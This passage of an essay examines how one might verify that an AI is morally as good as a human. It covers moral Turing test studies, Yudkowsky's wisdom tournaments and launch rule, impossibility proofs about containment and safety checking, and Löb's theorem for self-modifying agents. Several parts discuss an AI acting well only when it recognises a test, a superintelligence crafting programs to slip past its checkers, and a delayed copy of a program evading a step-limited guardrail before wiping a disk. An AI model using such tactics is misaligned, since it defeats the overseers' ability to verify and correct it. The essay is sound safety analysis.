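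An AI that agreed perfectly with human moral verdicts would also reproduce human moral mistakes. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) compares moral questions with arithmetic. A program that perfectly predicted how people answer arithmetic questions would repeat their errors, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller, and nobody would call it good at arithmetic. Matching human verdicts also gives little assurance about how an AI would handle the crises Yudkowsky had in mind, because no human has faced them and so there are no verdicts to match.

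### Reasons as good as a person's

If an AI reasons about morality as well as a person does, there is more hope that it will cope with a new problem. The evidence would have to show that the AI notices what matters in an unfamiliar case, weighs it sensibly and reaches a conclusion that follows. The evidence would also have to show that the AI acts for the reasons it gives.

In 2000 Colin Allen and two colleagues proposed a moral Turing test, in which a machine passes if judges can't tell its moral conversation from a human's. Because a machine could fail by being too good, they also suggested a comparative version, in which judges who don't know the sources say which answers are more moral. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues ran both versions in *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024). Philosophy undergraduates, 68 in all, had explained why acts such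 as robbing a man at gunpoint are or aren't wrong, and the researchers paired each of the ten best answers with one from OpenAI's GPT-4. A sample of 286 American adults compared the answers in each pair without knowing that a machine had written any of them.

Participants preferred GPT-4's answers, which they rated as more intelligent, fairer, more trustworthy and more virtuous. The typical lead was modest, at 1.4 on a scale from -10 to 10. When the researchers revealed that a machine had written one answer in each pair, the typical participant identified it seven times in ten. GPT-4 therefore passed the comparative test, but its answers were too easy to identify for it to pass the original one.

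About 70 per cent of the participants said the two differed in word choice, and the same share mentioned length. Readers who can recognise a machine's writing by its polish may also rate it more highly for that polish. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a published reply, attributes the result to style.

In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) dealt with much of this problem by giving GPT-4 a sample of Kwame Anthony Appiah's prose to imitate. Appiah is a philosopher who writes the *New York Times* column The Ethicist, and they compared GPT-4's advice with his on 20 dilemmas that the column had published too late for GPT-4 to have learned his answers. The 187 raters included MBA students, academics and clergy, and none of them knew who had written what. Raters who scored single pieces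 of advice for usefulness found no clear difference, while those who had to choose between the two preferred GPT-4's advice 57 per cent of the time. The ethics experts chose it 55.5 per cent of the time, but there were too few of them to rule out chance.

*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared the newer GPT-4o with the same columnist. According to The Decoder, 900 people rated the advice on 50 dilemmas and found GPT-4o's more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful, but no more nuanced. Meincke and colleagues note that some of those columns may have been in GPT-4o's training data. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American to treat such findings with caution because the column's questions are so hard.

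People also judge advice partly by who they think wrote it. *The Moral Turing Test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2024) found that 230 participants preferred the models' moral assessments to those of humans, but agreed less with any assessment they took to be a machine's. In an experiment by Meincke and colleagues with 642 people, 72.6 per cent wanted advice from a human before they had seen any. Among those who read both a human's and an AI's advice, 53.2 per cent preferred the human's when told which was which, compared with 46.3 per cent when not told. Any panel certifying an AI should therefore not be told which answers are the AI's.

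These studies measure how good the reasoning looks to readers once someone else has picked out the problem. To test that limitation directly, Kilov and colleagues asked six language models and members of the public to identify what mattered morally in a scenario, say how much it mattered, explain why, reach a conclusion, and name any missing information. On 12 scenarios from published research, 590 assessors judged none of the models clearly worse than the public at any of these five tasks, and judged GPT-4o clearly better at four.

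The researchers then wrote 12 new scenarios, removed morally loaded words such as "steal", and buried the important facts among irrelevant ones. This time 586 assessors found three of the six models clearly worse than the public at spotting what mattered. The gap was largest for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that an assessor would prefer its answer to the human one about 41 per cent of the time. The deficit is modest, but it is in the skill an AI would need most in a situation that nobody had described to it beforehand. The assessors also rated professional philosophers no higher than the public. Either philosophers have no special skill at these tasks, or lay assessors are poor at detecting it, in which case their judgements of the AI are less reliable too.

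More recent models do better on a related task. For an earlier benchmark, MoReBench, philosophers wrote checklists of what a good analysis of each dilemma should mention, and models' free-form answers covered only about 60 to 75 per cent of the items. Zhu and Lazar thought this comparison unfair, so they asked the models to write checklists too. On 100 dilemmas, the checklists by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro covered between 83.6 and 89 per cent of the philosophers' items and included many points the philosophers had missed. Zhu and Lazar also found that 44 per cent of the philosophers' checklists broke the benchmark's own rules. Correcting this raised the models' original scores by 18.4 points on average.

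This is good evidence that models know which considerations are relevant to a dilemma. It is weaker evidence of judgment, because LLaMA 3.2 3B, a model small enough to run on a phone, covered 81 per cent of the items but scored only 54 on its free-form answers. Zhu and Lazar agree that listing considerations is a different ability from organising them into a sound answer.

All of this work is about what models write. Yudkowsky also asked the AI to be as altruistic as a human, but someone with no altruism can write a wise advice column. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that if moral competence includes motivation, responsibility and concern for others, current models lack it, however acceptable their answers. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) cites two studies in which models' stated moral positions diverged from their decisions. People are often hypocrites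 too, so to show that an AI is as good as a human, researchers would have to measure that gap in both.

### Standing up to stress

Yudkowsky thought he could trust his own altruism partly because it had survived the biased mind he was born with, a world full of misinformation, and several discoveries that completely overturned his philosophy. An AI built to be good from the start has never had to survive anything like this, so he wanted harsher tests. If it handles problems its builders expected, that is weak evidence of how it would handle a surprise.

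He meant wisdom tournaments to supply the hardship. In the milder kind, the AI goes back to a moral problem that its programmers once found shocking and tries to solve it without the knowledge they later gave it. It can do this more honestly than a person could, because it can suppress its memories and solve the same problem repeatedly. A solution counts only if it uses a general method, one that relies on no more advance knowledge of the answer than the programmer had when she first solved the problem. In the harsher kind, the AI has to cope with sabotage that includes false information, planted bugs, unreliable simulated hardware and an added instinct to kill. It also faces cases in which a good end seems to justify a terrible means.

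Yudkowsky saw that it would be extremely dangerous to build a murderous AI and switch it on to see what happened. The best plan he could think of was for the AI to imagine the damaged version of itself, read all its thoughts, and stop it if it began to plan an escape. The AI would build one layer of safeguards for trouble twice as bad as expected and another for trouble ten times as bad. If the weaker layer ever failed, that would be a signal to give up on tournaments, perhaps for good.

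This makes the tournament safer but weaker as evidence. The AI whose Friendliness is in question would run the test, guard it and report the result. Yudkowsky meant the tournaments partly as training, and for that purpose this is reasonable. For verification, someone else would have to read the imagined thoughts, which raises the same difficulty as the flight recorder. An AI that can tell a tournament from real life might also behave well only in the tournament.

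To verify that a seed AI is as good as a human, researchers also need to know how humans do on the same tests. Yudkowsky hoped for an AI that could easily handle moral tests "that would have broken Gandhi", but nobody gave Gandhi those tests, and at least one of them, switching off half of his brain, would have been impossible. Researchers can give milder tests to both people and AI models. Zhu and Lazar report one finding that irrelevant emotional details can shift models' moral judgments by more than 30 per cent, even in fairly clear-cut cases, and another that models show some human biases in exaggerated form. Garcia and colleagues found that models reacted more strongly than people to whether a dilemma was framed in personal terms. On this evidence, the models tested are less robust than people in at least some respects.

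Suppose an AI passes every trial. If it really fails a fraction *p* of the time, its chance of getting through *n* independent trials without a failure is

(1 − *p*)^*n* ≈ e^(−*pn*).

If a system fails each trial independently with probability *p*, the chance that it gets through *n* trials without failing is about 5 per cent when *pn* is 3. So after *n* clean trials, we can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After 3,000 clean trials, a rate of 0.1 per cent is still possible, which would mean 1,000 failures in a million decisions. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million clean trials.

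Asking for a comparison with people instead of a guarantee makes the task much easier. If people fail one trial in ten, 29 trials without a failure are enough to show with the same confidence that the AI fails less often, because an AI that failed as often as people do would get through all 29 less than 5 per cent of the time (0.9^29 ≈ 0.047). But the trials must be independent, and 3,000 variations on the same few dilemmas might all miss the same flaw. The trials must also be a fair sample of what the AI will face, and Yudkowsky himself says nobody knows what that is.

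### An upload for comparison

None of these studies shows whether an AI would stay as good as a human after improving itself, because researchers compared people with models that weren't changing. To show that, they would need either a record of good conduct through many rounds of self-improvement or a proof that the relevant property survives each round. Good conduct at low levels of ability may not continue at high ones, and whether a proof could work depends on what happens to a machine's goals when it rewrites itself.

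There is also no human case to compare the AI with, because no person has ever improved herself to superintelligence. Yudkowsky therefore considered an imaginary one, an "upload", meaning a person copied into a computer. He asked whether it would be safer for an upload, or a community of them, to become the first superintelligence instead of an AI. He answered that, ideally, someone with a working uploading device would still choose to have the AI go first.

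An uploaded human is a natural alternative to a seed AI because people have long experience of judging one another, but that experience is with humans who can't edit their own brains. Choosing the person carefully guards against uploading someone who was bad all along, but not against a botched enhancement, a risk that worried Yudkowsky and later Bostrom. The comparison is therefore between two minds that nobody has observed, and only some of what people know about the upload would still be true after it was enhanced.

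### When to stop waiting

An AI might fall short of Yudkowsky's ideal and still be the best choice available. His account of "sufficient" convergence gives a rule for this case. He hoped that an AI's morality would converge, meaning that it would turn out the same whatever small mistakes its programmers had made. If it didn't converge completely, it should at least agree with people as far as they agree with one another. For instance, he guessed that 95 per cent of people would object to exterminating humanity to solve the Riemann hypothesis, so the AI must object too. He also wanted any questions left open to matter very little to any one person, compared with what everyone stood to gain.

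His other condition for launch is that the AI should be at least as good as any living human, or any upload improved to superintelligence. If it isn't plainly that good, its extra risk compared with an upload should be small next to the risk of another catastrophe, such as biological warfare or an unfriendly AI, while people wait. The same test applies to the choice between launching today's AI and waiting for a better one.

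Yudkowsky gave no figures, so the ones that follow are invented. Suppose that an AI is ready now and has a 6 per cent chance of turning out disastrously. An upload would have a 5 per cent chance but won't be ready for five years, and in each of those years there is a 2 per cent chance of some other catastrophe. Either mind would put an end to the other dangers if it turned out well. The chance of a catastrophe during the wait is

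1 − 0.98^5 ≈ 9.6 per cent.

The AI's extra risk is one percentage point, which is small beside 9.6, so under Yudkowsky's rule people should launch it. Comparing the total risks leads to the same choice, because launching now carries a 6 per cent risk and waiting for the upload carries 1 − (0.98^5 × 0.95), or about 14.1 per cent. On the totals alone, people should launch even an AI with a 13 per cent risk. Yudkowsky's rule seems stricter, because it would be odd to call an extra risk of eight points small beside 9.6.

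The result depends heavily on the 6 per cent, which someone has to estimate from tests, inspections and arguments that may be mistaken. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that this evidence is worthless, in which case the true risk is 90 per cent. The overall risk is then 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 90, or 14.4 per cent, and people should wait. If that chance is 9 per cent, the overall risk is about 13.6 per cent and they should launch, but nobody could judge the quality of the evidence finely enough to tell the two cases apart.

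A team that expects to learn a lot soon about an AI's risk has a reason to delay launching it, even when its best estimate favours going ahead. Suppose the average risk is still 6 per cent, but this reflects a 90 per cent chance that the risk is only 1 per cent and a 10 per cent chance that it is 51 per cent. If another year of work would reveal which, people could launch the AI after that year if the risk proved to be 1 per cent, for a total risk of about 3 per cent, and otherwise wait for the upload, for a total of 14.1 per cent. The average over the two cases is about 4.1 per cent, which is lower than the 6 per cent risk of launching at once.

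### Whether a human is good enough

People usually behave decently when others can stop them. Lawyers can appeal a magistrate's decision and voters can remove a president, but nobody could overrule or remove a superintelligence. Rulers with nearly unlimited power have a poor record, and an AI exactly as good as a typical human might do as badly.

Yudkowsky accepted most of this. He wrote that humans "are not very trustworthy", but that evolution has also made them want others to be trustworthy, so a group can often correct its members' faults. He compared humans to Lego bricks, which people have to snap together in large numbers to get roughly the shape they want, and AI to clay, which can take any shape by itself. He thought selfishness and self-serving beliefs came from evolution, so an AI wouldn't have them unless someone put them there.

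This reply is weaker now than it was in 2001. Language models learn from human writing, and the exaggerated biases that Zhu and Lazar mention suggest that they also learn some human faults. Removing those faults wouldn't be enough, because a machine without human vices might also lack human scruples.

Yudkowsky can also reply that the standard is only comparative. If power corrupts people, it would corrupt the upload too, and an AI that does better than the upload is still the best candidate available. This is a good answer if one of them has to be built. But people might prefer to build neither, and then doing better than a bad candidate wouldn't be enough. Yudkowsky thought that humanity as a whole could not choose this. He argued that computers would keep getting cheaper until some defiant country, and eventually a lone hacker, built an AI anyway. He suggested that anyone who disagreed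 should first try to get the whole world to give up nuclear weapons, which have few civilian uses.

The launch rule depends on how dangerous it is to wait for a while, though he may be right that people can't wait forever. If the yearly risk of another catastrophe in the invented example were 0.1 per cent instead of 2 per cent, waiting five years would add only about half a percentage point. The total risk of waiting for the upload would then be about 5.5 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for the AI, so under the rule the AI should stay switched off.

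## What the impossibility proofs show

Yudkowsky's launch rule depends on an estimate of how likely an AI is to turn out disastrously. Several computer scientists argue that mathematics limits how accurate such an estimate can be. They have published proofs that nobody can predict a superintelligence and that no program can reliably identify harmful programs. Most of the mathematics is sound, but it applies less directly to a real machine than the papers' titles suggest.

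### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, gives a proof by contradiction that is only a few lines long:

1. Suppose a person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
2. Then she can make the same decisions herself.
3. So she is as intelligent as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition is false.

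The argument extends the point about Deep Blue's moves to decisions of every kind. Like that point, it rules out only a person who never gets a prediction wrong. It does not rule out someone who correctly predicts 99 decisions in 100, including every one that could hurt people.

Step 3 also leaves out how the person knows. Suppose a chess grandmaster tells her daughter which moves she has prepared for a game. The daughter can now predict those moves and could play them herself, but she is no better at chess. Similarly, a superintelligence could announce its plans and keep to them, which would let people predict those actions without being as intelligent as it is. Yampolskiy could reply that he means prediction without help, but people living with such a machine will use any help available.

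He concedes that people may still make statistical predictions that beat chance, and that his result only limits how good those predictions can be. He also cites Israeli and Goldenfeld, who found that some processes can be predicted in rough outline even when the only way to find their exact state after a million steps is to work through every step.

Yampolskiy's proof doesn't establish his conclusion that unpredictability will "forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility". The guarantee about the water tank, for example, didn't depend on predicting when the AI would open the valve.

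In their 2021 survey *Impossibility Results in AI*, Mario Brcic and Yampolskiy acknowledge that Yampolskiy's proof relies on an unstated definition of superhuman intelligence and doesn't rule out imperfect predictions that are precise enough to be useful. They leave open how much predictability would be enough.

### A program that does the opposite

Many of the other proofs go back to Alan Turing's work in the 1930s on the halting problem. Some programs finish, or halt, while others run forever, such as one that keeps adding 1 to a number. The problem is to write a single checker that takes the text of any program and its input, and always works out correctly whether the program will halt. Running the program isn't enough, because one that hasn't halted after a year might halt the next day. Turing proved that no such checker can exist.

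Similar reasoning applies to harm. Suppose someone claims to have written `is_safe`, a checker that examines any program and always reports correctly, in a finite time, whether it is harmless. Somebody else can then write this program:

```
program contrary:
    if is_safe(contrary):
        do_harm()
    else:
        stop
```

If the checker reports that `contrary` is harmless, `contrary` does harm. If the checker reports that it is harmful, it stops without hurting anyone. The checker is wrong either way, and the argument doesn't depend on how it works, so no checker can be right about every program. (A program can refer to itself like this, for example by reading its own code from the computer's memory.)

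In 1953 the mathematician H. G. Rice proved a much more general result, now called Rice's theorem. If some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no checker can correctly decide for every program whether it behaves that way. This applies to "never prints the letter X" as well as "never harms anyone". It doesn't apply to properties of a program's text, such as being under 100 lines long, because a checker can count the lines.

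A program can be hard to judge even without self-reference. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens a safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, still unproved, is that no such number exists, and there are no exceptions below 4 × 10^18. The program is short and easy to read, but nobody knows whether it will ever open the safe. A proof of the conjecture would show that the program is harmless, so this case is hard but may not be impossible.

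Watching a program is a better way to show that it is dangerous than to show that it is safe. An observer who sees the Goldbach program open the safe knows that the program is dangerous, but even if it has kept the safe shut for a century, it might still open it at the next step. Pérez-Acle proves that some rules are even harder to check, such as a rule that every customer must eventually get an answer. An observer can't confirm that a program has broken this rule, because a customer who is still waiting may get an answer tomorrow, or that it obeys the rule, because the next customer may wait forever.

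Turing's and Rice's results apply to checkers that must give a verdict on every program. A checker can avoid mistakes by approving only the programs it can prove harmless and giving no verdict on the rest. It will then fail to approve some harmless programs, possibly including the Goldbach one. People building a superintelligence could accept that, as long as the checker approves at least one useful design.

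### Harm and containment

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, applied Turing's result to superintelligence, and the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the paper in 2021. They start with a function, Harm(R, D), that would report whether running program R on input D harms humans. To show that nobody can write it, they describe a program that takes any other program T and an input I for it:

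```
HaltHarm(T, I):
    run T on I
    harm humans
```

The program HaltHarm runs another program, T, on an input I and harms humans only after T halts. T does no harm itself because it runs in isolation, so HaltHarm harms humans exactly when T halts on I. Anyone with a working Harm function, which determines whether a program will harm humans, could apply it to HaltHarm to find out whether any given program halts on a given input. Turing proved that no procedure can do this for every program and input.

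"Superintelligence Cannot be Contained" extends the undecidability of the halting problem to superintelligence. It assumes that the machine can simulate any program, that its input can contain any program, and that its language includes at least one operation that harms humans. It concludes that no program can solve the containment problem.

The result about harm is correct, but the conclusion about containment depends on an unusual definition. Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable if some strategy stops it whenever there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. By this definition, a prison that keeps every door locked doesn't contain its prisoners, because it also holds those who would have gone home peacefully. They list methods that Bostrom had discussed, such as isolating the AI, running it on inferior hardware and setting triggers that shut it down, but their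 theorem doesn't show that any of these would fail. They point out that complete isolation would give up the AI's benefits, which is a serious drawback but doesn't make containment impossible.

The proof also has little to do with intelligence. An ordinary laptop can simulate any program if it has enough memory, and the paper quotes Turing's remark that a disciplined man with paper, pencil and rubber "is in effect a universal machine". People employ clerks even though, by the same reasoning, no procedure can always identify which instructions would lead an obedient clerk to do harm. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that we run billions of programs without formal guarantees and are confident in them for practical purposes. They doubt that this confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, but admit that computability theory cannot settle the question.

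The impossibility proofs assume a machine that will run any program in its input, including one whose only instruction is to harm humans. We already know that such a machine is unsafe, and nobody should want to build it. A machine that refuses some instructions is more interesting, and these results don't rule out a proof that its refusals are reliable.

### Players who learn from each other

In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001), Dean Foster and Peyton Young proved a limit on prediction in games where each player is unsure how much the other values each result. As Brcic and Yampolskiy summarise it, even perfectly rational players in such games may be impossible to predict, because each player's decisions influence the other's behaviour. This limit does not depend on one player being smarter than the other. Further assumptions about the game can make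 prediction possible.

A coin game illustrates the problem. Ann and Bob each show heads or tails. Ann wins if the coins match, and Bob wins if they don't. Ann notices that Bob favours heads, so she starts showing heads. Bob notices and switches to tails, so the pattern she learned disappears because she used it. If she knew exactly what each result was worth to him, she might be able to calculate how he would play without watching him. Since she doesn't, she has to learn from his play, which changes as she acts on what she learns.

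This result has little bearing on forecasts made before an AI is switched on, because its builders are not yet playing against it. It matters more once the AI can see how people respond to it, especially if it can read their forecasts. Brcic and Yampolskiy mention a related proof by Koppl and Rosser that no computer can perfectly forecast an economy if the people in that economy know the computer's forecasting program.

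But Ann can protect herself without predicting Bob. If she tosses her coin instead of choosing a side, she will win half the time on average whatever he does. She can guarantee this because the rules allow Bob only two moves. People would find it much harder to work out an equally safe policy towards a superintelligence whose options they couldn't list.

### Theorems and informal arguments

Brcic and Yampolskiy's survey lists more than 40 impossibility claims and marks each as proved, unproved or proved without full rigour. It marks Turing's theorem, Rice's theorem, Foster and Young's result and Alfonseca and colleagues' result as proved. But it describes Alfonseca and colleagues' result more narrowly than the title of their paper does, as the inability to prevent harm "by recognizing the intent ahead of time". That narrower claim doesn't rule out physically confining the AI.

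In their survey, Brcic and Yampolskiy rate Yampolskiy's own claims lower, and these ratings are easier to trust because he helped to give them. They rate his unpredictability proof and his proof that humanity cannot control a superior intelligence as not fully rigorous. They point out that the second proof would equally show that nobody can perfectly control another human being, or even themselves. They rate as unproved his claim that an intelligent system cannot always give an explanation that is both fully accurate and comprehensible, because the argument treats an explanation as a mathematical proof.

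The survey concludes that a 100 per cent guarantee of safety is impossible, partly because nobody knows the ultimate laws of the physical world, but that probabilistic guarantees are possible. Most engineers would accept that the same is true of bridges.

*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026) goes much further. It claims to prove from Turing's theorem and Gödel's incompleteness theorems that perfect alignment, meaning full agreement between an AI's conduct and human values, is unattainable for sufficiently general AI. (Gödel showed that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic leaves some statements neither provable nor refutable.) The paper therefore suggests letting AI agents with different aims keep one another in check. In its experiment, language models held ten debates on ethics, and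 open models changed their opinions more often than proprietary ones. That result doesn't show whether alignment is possible. Undecidability alone couldn't establish that misalignment is inevitable either, because a program that prints "hello" and stops is harmless even though no checker can sort all programs correctly.

### All programs and one program

Turing and Rice proved that no single method can predict the behaviour of every program. This leaves open whether a particular program can be proved safe.

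Alfonseca and colleagues give the example of busy beavers. A busy beaver is a program that writes the most marks before halting of any halting program its size. No general method can identify busy beavers, but individual cases can be settled. In 2016 there were about 40 programs with five internal states that researchers believed would run forever, though nobody had proved it. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled every five-state case with a computer-checked proof. Larger programs can be far harder to settle, and one six-state program found in 2010 runs for more than 10^36,534 steps before it halts.

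Builders have an advantage over the busy beaver researchers because they can choose a program that is easy to prove things about. They can do this even in a language in which programmers can write any program. A programmer could write the tank's gate in such a language, and the proof about the gate would still hold. So a superintelligence's use of such a language wouldn't rule out this approach, though Alfonseca and colleagues argue that it would. They have a better point when they say that the machine's input would be the state of the world, because a proof would then have to cover a vast range of situations.

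*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) argues for building AI that people can prove things about. It accepts that no method can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned. It proposes starting with a few components already proved aligned and combining them only in ways that preserve alignment. This produces an unlimited number of AI systems, each with a proof that it is aligned.

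They also want every AI to halt. An ordinary neural network always does, because it does a fixed amount of calculation on each input. If its input is *L* bits long, there are 2^*L* possible inputs, and a checker could in principle run the network on all of them. A separate program, which they call the judge, would decide whether each output was acceptable. Alignment is then decidable, but for a black-and-white picture of only 28 by 28 pixels the checker would have to try 2^784 inputs, or about 10^236.

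Melo and colleagues therefore suggest an easier method. The judge checks each output as the network produces it and replaces any unacceptable one with a harmless default. This makes it easy to prove that every final output is acceptable to the judge, even if nobody understands the network. But the method works only if the network halts, since the judge can't check an output that never arrives. An AI agent that keeps calling a language model in a loop might run forever, so they would add a counter that stops it after a fixed number of steps.

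They also describe an AI that loses utility the longer it runs, until no reward could make it worth continuing. This is less secure than a counter, because it works only if the AI maximises that utility, which someone would have to verify. Neither method limits what the AI does before it stops, and an agent with an internet connection could do a lot of damage in an hour.

The judge is a bigger problem, because the proof assumes that someone has already written it. Melo and colleagues say that writing it is the main practical difficulty, and that making alignment decidable doesn't make an AI aligned. A judge that checked for rude words would be easy to write, and the proof would still hold, but the AI could explain how to make a nerve agent without using any rude words. A judge that rejected everything harmful would again require an accurate model of the world.

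Even when people agree on the property, any set of rules that never approves an unsafe program will also fail to approve some harmless ones. Pérez-Acle shows this with a program that opens the safe if the rules approve it and otherwise does nothing. Approving it would be a mistake, so the rules never do, and the program is harmless. It is only slightly longer than the rules. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) has a related result about checking whether an AI's response to an input complies with a policy. Any fixed verifier that never wrongly approves a response will fail to certify some compliant cases once they are complex enough.

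These results show that any fixed set of rules will fail to approve some harmless programs. They don't show that useful AI systems must be among them, and a builder can avoid writing a program like Pérez-Acle's. Someone who receives a finished AI from elsewhere has less control over how it was written. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, accept that someone could in principle prove a single agent safe, but they point out that no certification method chosen in advance is sure to work on the particular agent being checked.

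One impossibility proof concerns a language model that can run programs and read the results, as many current AI agents do. In the main example, the agent runs one program, waits for it to finish, and then runs a dangerous one. The agent is unsafe exactly when the first program halts, so its users can't in general tell which inputs are safe. A list of approved tools doesn't solve the problem if it includes an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, because the agent can give the interpreter a dangerous program as input.

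### Finite machines and time limits

Real computers have limited memory, and people can switch them off after an hour. Under these limits, the halting problem has a solution, because a checker can run a program for the full hour and see what it does. For an AI that acts on the world, the checker would have to run it in a sealed copy of the world.

Pérez-Acle shows that no checker can be right about what every program will do within a time limit and also be much faster than running the program. Otherwise, a program could run the checker on itself, get the verdict before the time limit and do the opposite. For a program with *m* bits of memory, the checker may need something like 2^*m* steps. For 100 bits, at a billion steps a second, that would take about 40 trillion years. Pérez-Acle also proves that a checker that is always right about programs of a given size needs roughly as much memory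 as they do, so a small program can't correctly check every large one.

The impossibility proofs concern worst cases, which may be rare. Pérez-Acle reports that in simulations with 2.2 million random programs, the difficulty came mainly from programs designed to defeat the checker. This is reassuring about ordinary software but less so about a superintelligence, which might design such programs to get something past its checkers.

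A time limit can also change the property being checked. Franco and Gershenson consider a guardrail that blocks any program that gives the same results as a known dangerous program within a set number of steps. A checker can decide this by running both programs. But if the dangerous program wipes a disk in 1,000 steps and the guardrail compares programs for 1,000 steps, a copy that waits 1,000 steps before starting will get through and then wipe the disk. Cutting off every program at 1,000 steps would stop the copy on that computer, but not on one that allowed more time.

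The same difficulty arises for an AI that changes itself. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies to Melo and colleagues. He grants that people can in principle check one fixed, finite system at one moment. But he cites Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem, which implies that no procedure can decide which statements hold in every finite structure. He also argues from Rice's theorem that no algorithm can tell in general whether a safe system will still be safe after it next modifies itself. On his view, only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can keep its safety certificate automatically.

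His theorems are about all the ways a system could modify itself, but builders need to check only the ones they allow. They could design an AI that modifies itself only after proving that the new version is still safe. The AI would then have to prove things about a successor that may be smarter than it is.

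## Whether a verified design stays verified when it rewrites itself

People who build a seed AI can inspect only the seed, not the later machines it leads to. The seed must judge its successor in advance, just as its builders had to judge the seed.

In *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein compare checking a military drone with checking an artificial general that runs an entire war. Engineers could use existing methods to check that the drone obeys certain rules of engagement. The general would be much harder to check because it would have far more freedom and might think of strategies that nobody expected. A seed AI that designs a superintelligence has to check something more like the general than the drone.

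*Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, describes an AI building its successor as a special case of the problem of getting someone to act on your behalf. The original AI has more control than a client has over a lawyer, because it decides exactly what its successor will be like. But the successor is much more intelligent than the original, and things can go wrong even if it isn't malicious.

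### Approving a successor without knowing its moves

By Vinge's Principle, the seed can't work out everything a smarter successor would do, so it has to judge the successor in more general terms. Soares and Fallenstein call this Vingean reflection. The online reference entry *Vingean reflection* gives the example of a chess player deciding whether to think for another minute. She can't know in advance what her further thoughts will be, but she wouldn't bother if she expected them to aim at losing the game.

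For example, an AI called Mark 1 might control the valve of a water tank that must never overflow, and be considering handing over to a better version, Mark 2. Mark 1 could try to list the times at which Mark 2 will open the valve and check each one. Or it could establish from Mark 2's design that Mark 2 will prove every action safe before taking it. That statement can be true even if Mark 1 doesn't know when Mark 2 will open the valve. Arbital expresses this as a rule that a successor's actions should appear only inside quantifiers, which are expressions like "every" and "whatever".

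Fallenstein and Soares reviewed research on agents that act only on formal proofs in their 2015 overview, *Vingean Reflection*. They thought real machines were unlikely to rely entirely on proofs, but proof-based agents were the best formal model they had. The usual model of a rational agent, which compares the expected utility of its options, doesn't fit the problem because it assumes that the agent can work out what its successor would do.

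### Löb's theorem

The best-known paper in this field is Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff's "Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI" (2013). An agent tiles if it can approve a successor that reasons by the same standards, which can approve another, and so on, like tiles repeating across a floor. The paper shows that a theorem from the 1950s is an obstacle even in this simple case.

Let *T* be a mathematical theory, which is a set of axioms and rules for drawing conclusions from them. Mark 1 and Mark 2 each take an action only if *T* proves that the action is safe. Suppose Mark 1 tries to reason that whatever Mark 2 does will be safe because *T* will have proved it safe. For Mark 1 to draw this conclusion, *T* must prove, for every action, that if *T* proves the action safe, then it is safe.

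Martin Löb showed that this almost never works. Write □*S* for "*T* proves *S*". For any theory that contains enough arithmetic to describe its own proofs, Löb's theorem is:

if *T* proves (□*S* → *S*), then *T* proves *S*.

A theory can therefore prove that its proofs of a statement are reliable only if it already proves the statement. Let *S* be "it is safe to leave the valve open all night", which is false because the house would flood. If *T* proved that its proofs of *S* are reliable, it would prove *S*. If it proved this about all its proofs, it would prove every action safe. Mark 1 would then trust Mark 2, but it would also trust a machine that opened the valve at random.

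The proof relies on a sentence that refers to itself, like the program `contrary`. Using a method of Gödel's, a logician can write a sentence *L* that means "if *T* proves *L*, then *S*". The argument then goes:

1. Suppose *T* proves that if *T* proves *S*, then *S* is true.
2. If *T* proved *L*, it would also prove that it had proved *L*. Those two facts together imply *S*, so *T* would prove *S*.
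3. *T* can follow the reasoning in step 2, so *T* proves that if *T* proves *L*, then *T* proves *S*.
4. From steps 1 and 3, *T* proves that if *T* proves *L*, then *S* is true.
5. That statement is *L*, so *T* has proved *L*.
6. By step 2, *T* also proves *S*.

If *S* is a contradiction such as 0 = 1, the theorem implies that a theory that can prove its own consistency can prove 0 = 1. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

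In *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, Ahrenbach (2024) found that the difficulty extends beyond arithmetic to the most popular logics of knowledge and belief, which philosophers and economists use to model rational people. The standard logic of knowledge assumes that whatever a person knows is true. If they can also consider sentences such as "If I know this sentence is true, then 1 + 1 = 2", Löb's theorem implies that they know everything, including things that are false. Ahrenbach considered letting people know false things, but said it would go against the whole history of Western philosophy. He proposed two logics with weaker axioms that avoid the problem.

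### Three generations

Mark 1 can still trust a successor that uses a weaker theory. Let *T*₀ be ordinary arithmetic. Let *T*₁ be *T*₀ plus the assumption that everything *T*₀ proves is true, and let *T*₂ be *T*₁ plus the same assumption about *T*₁.

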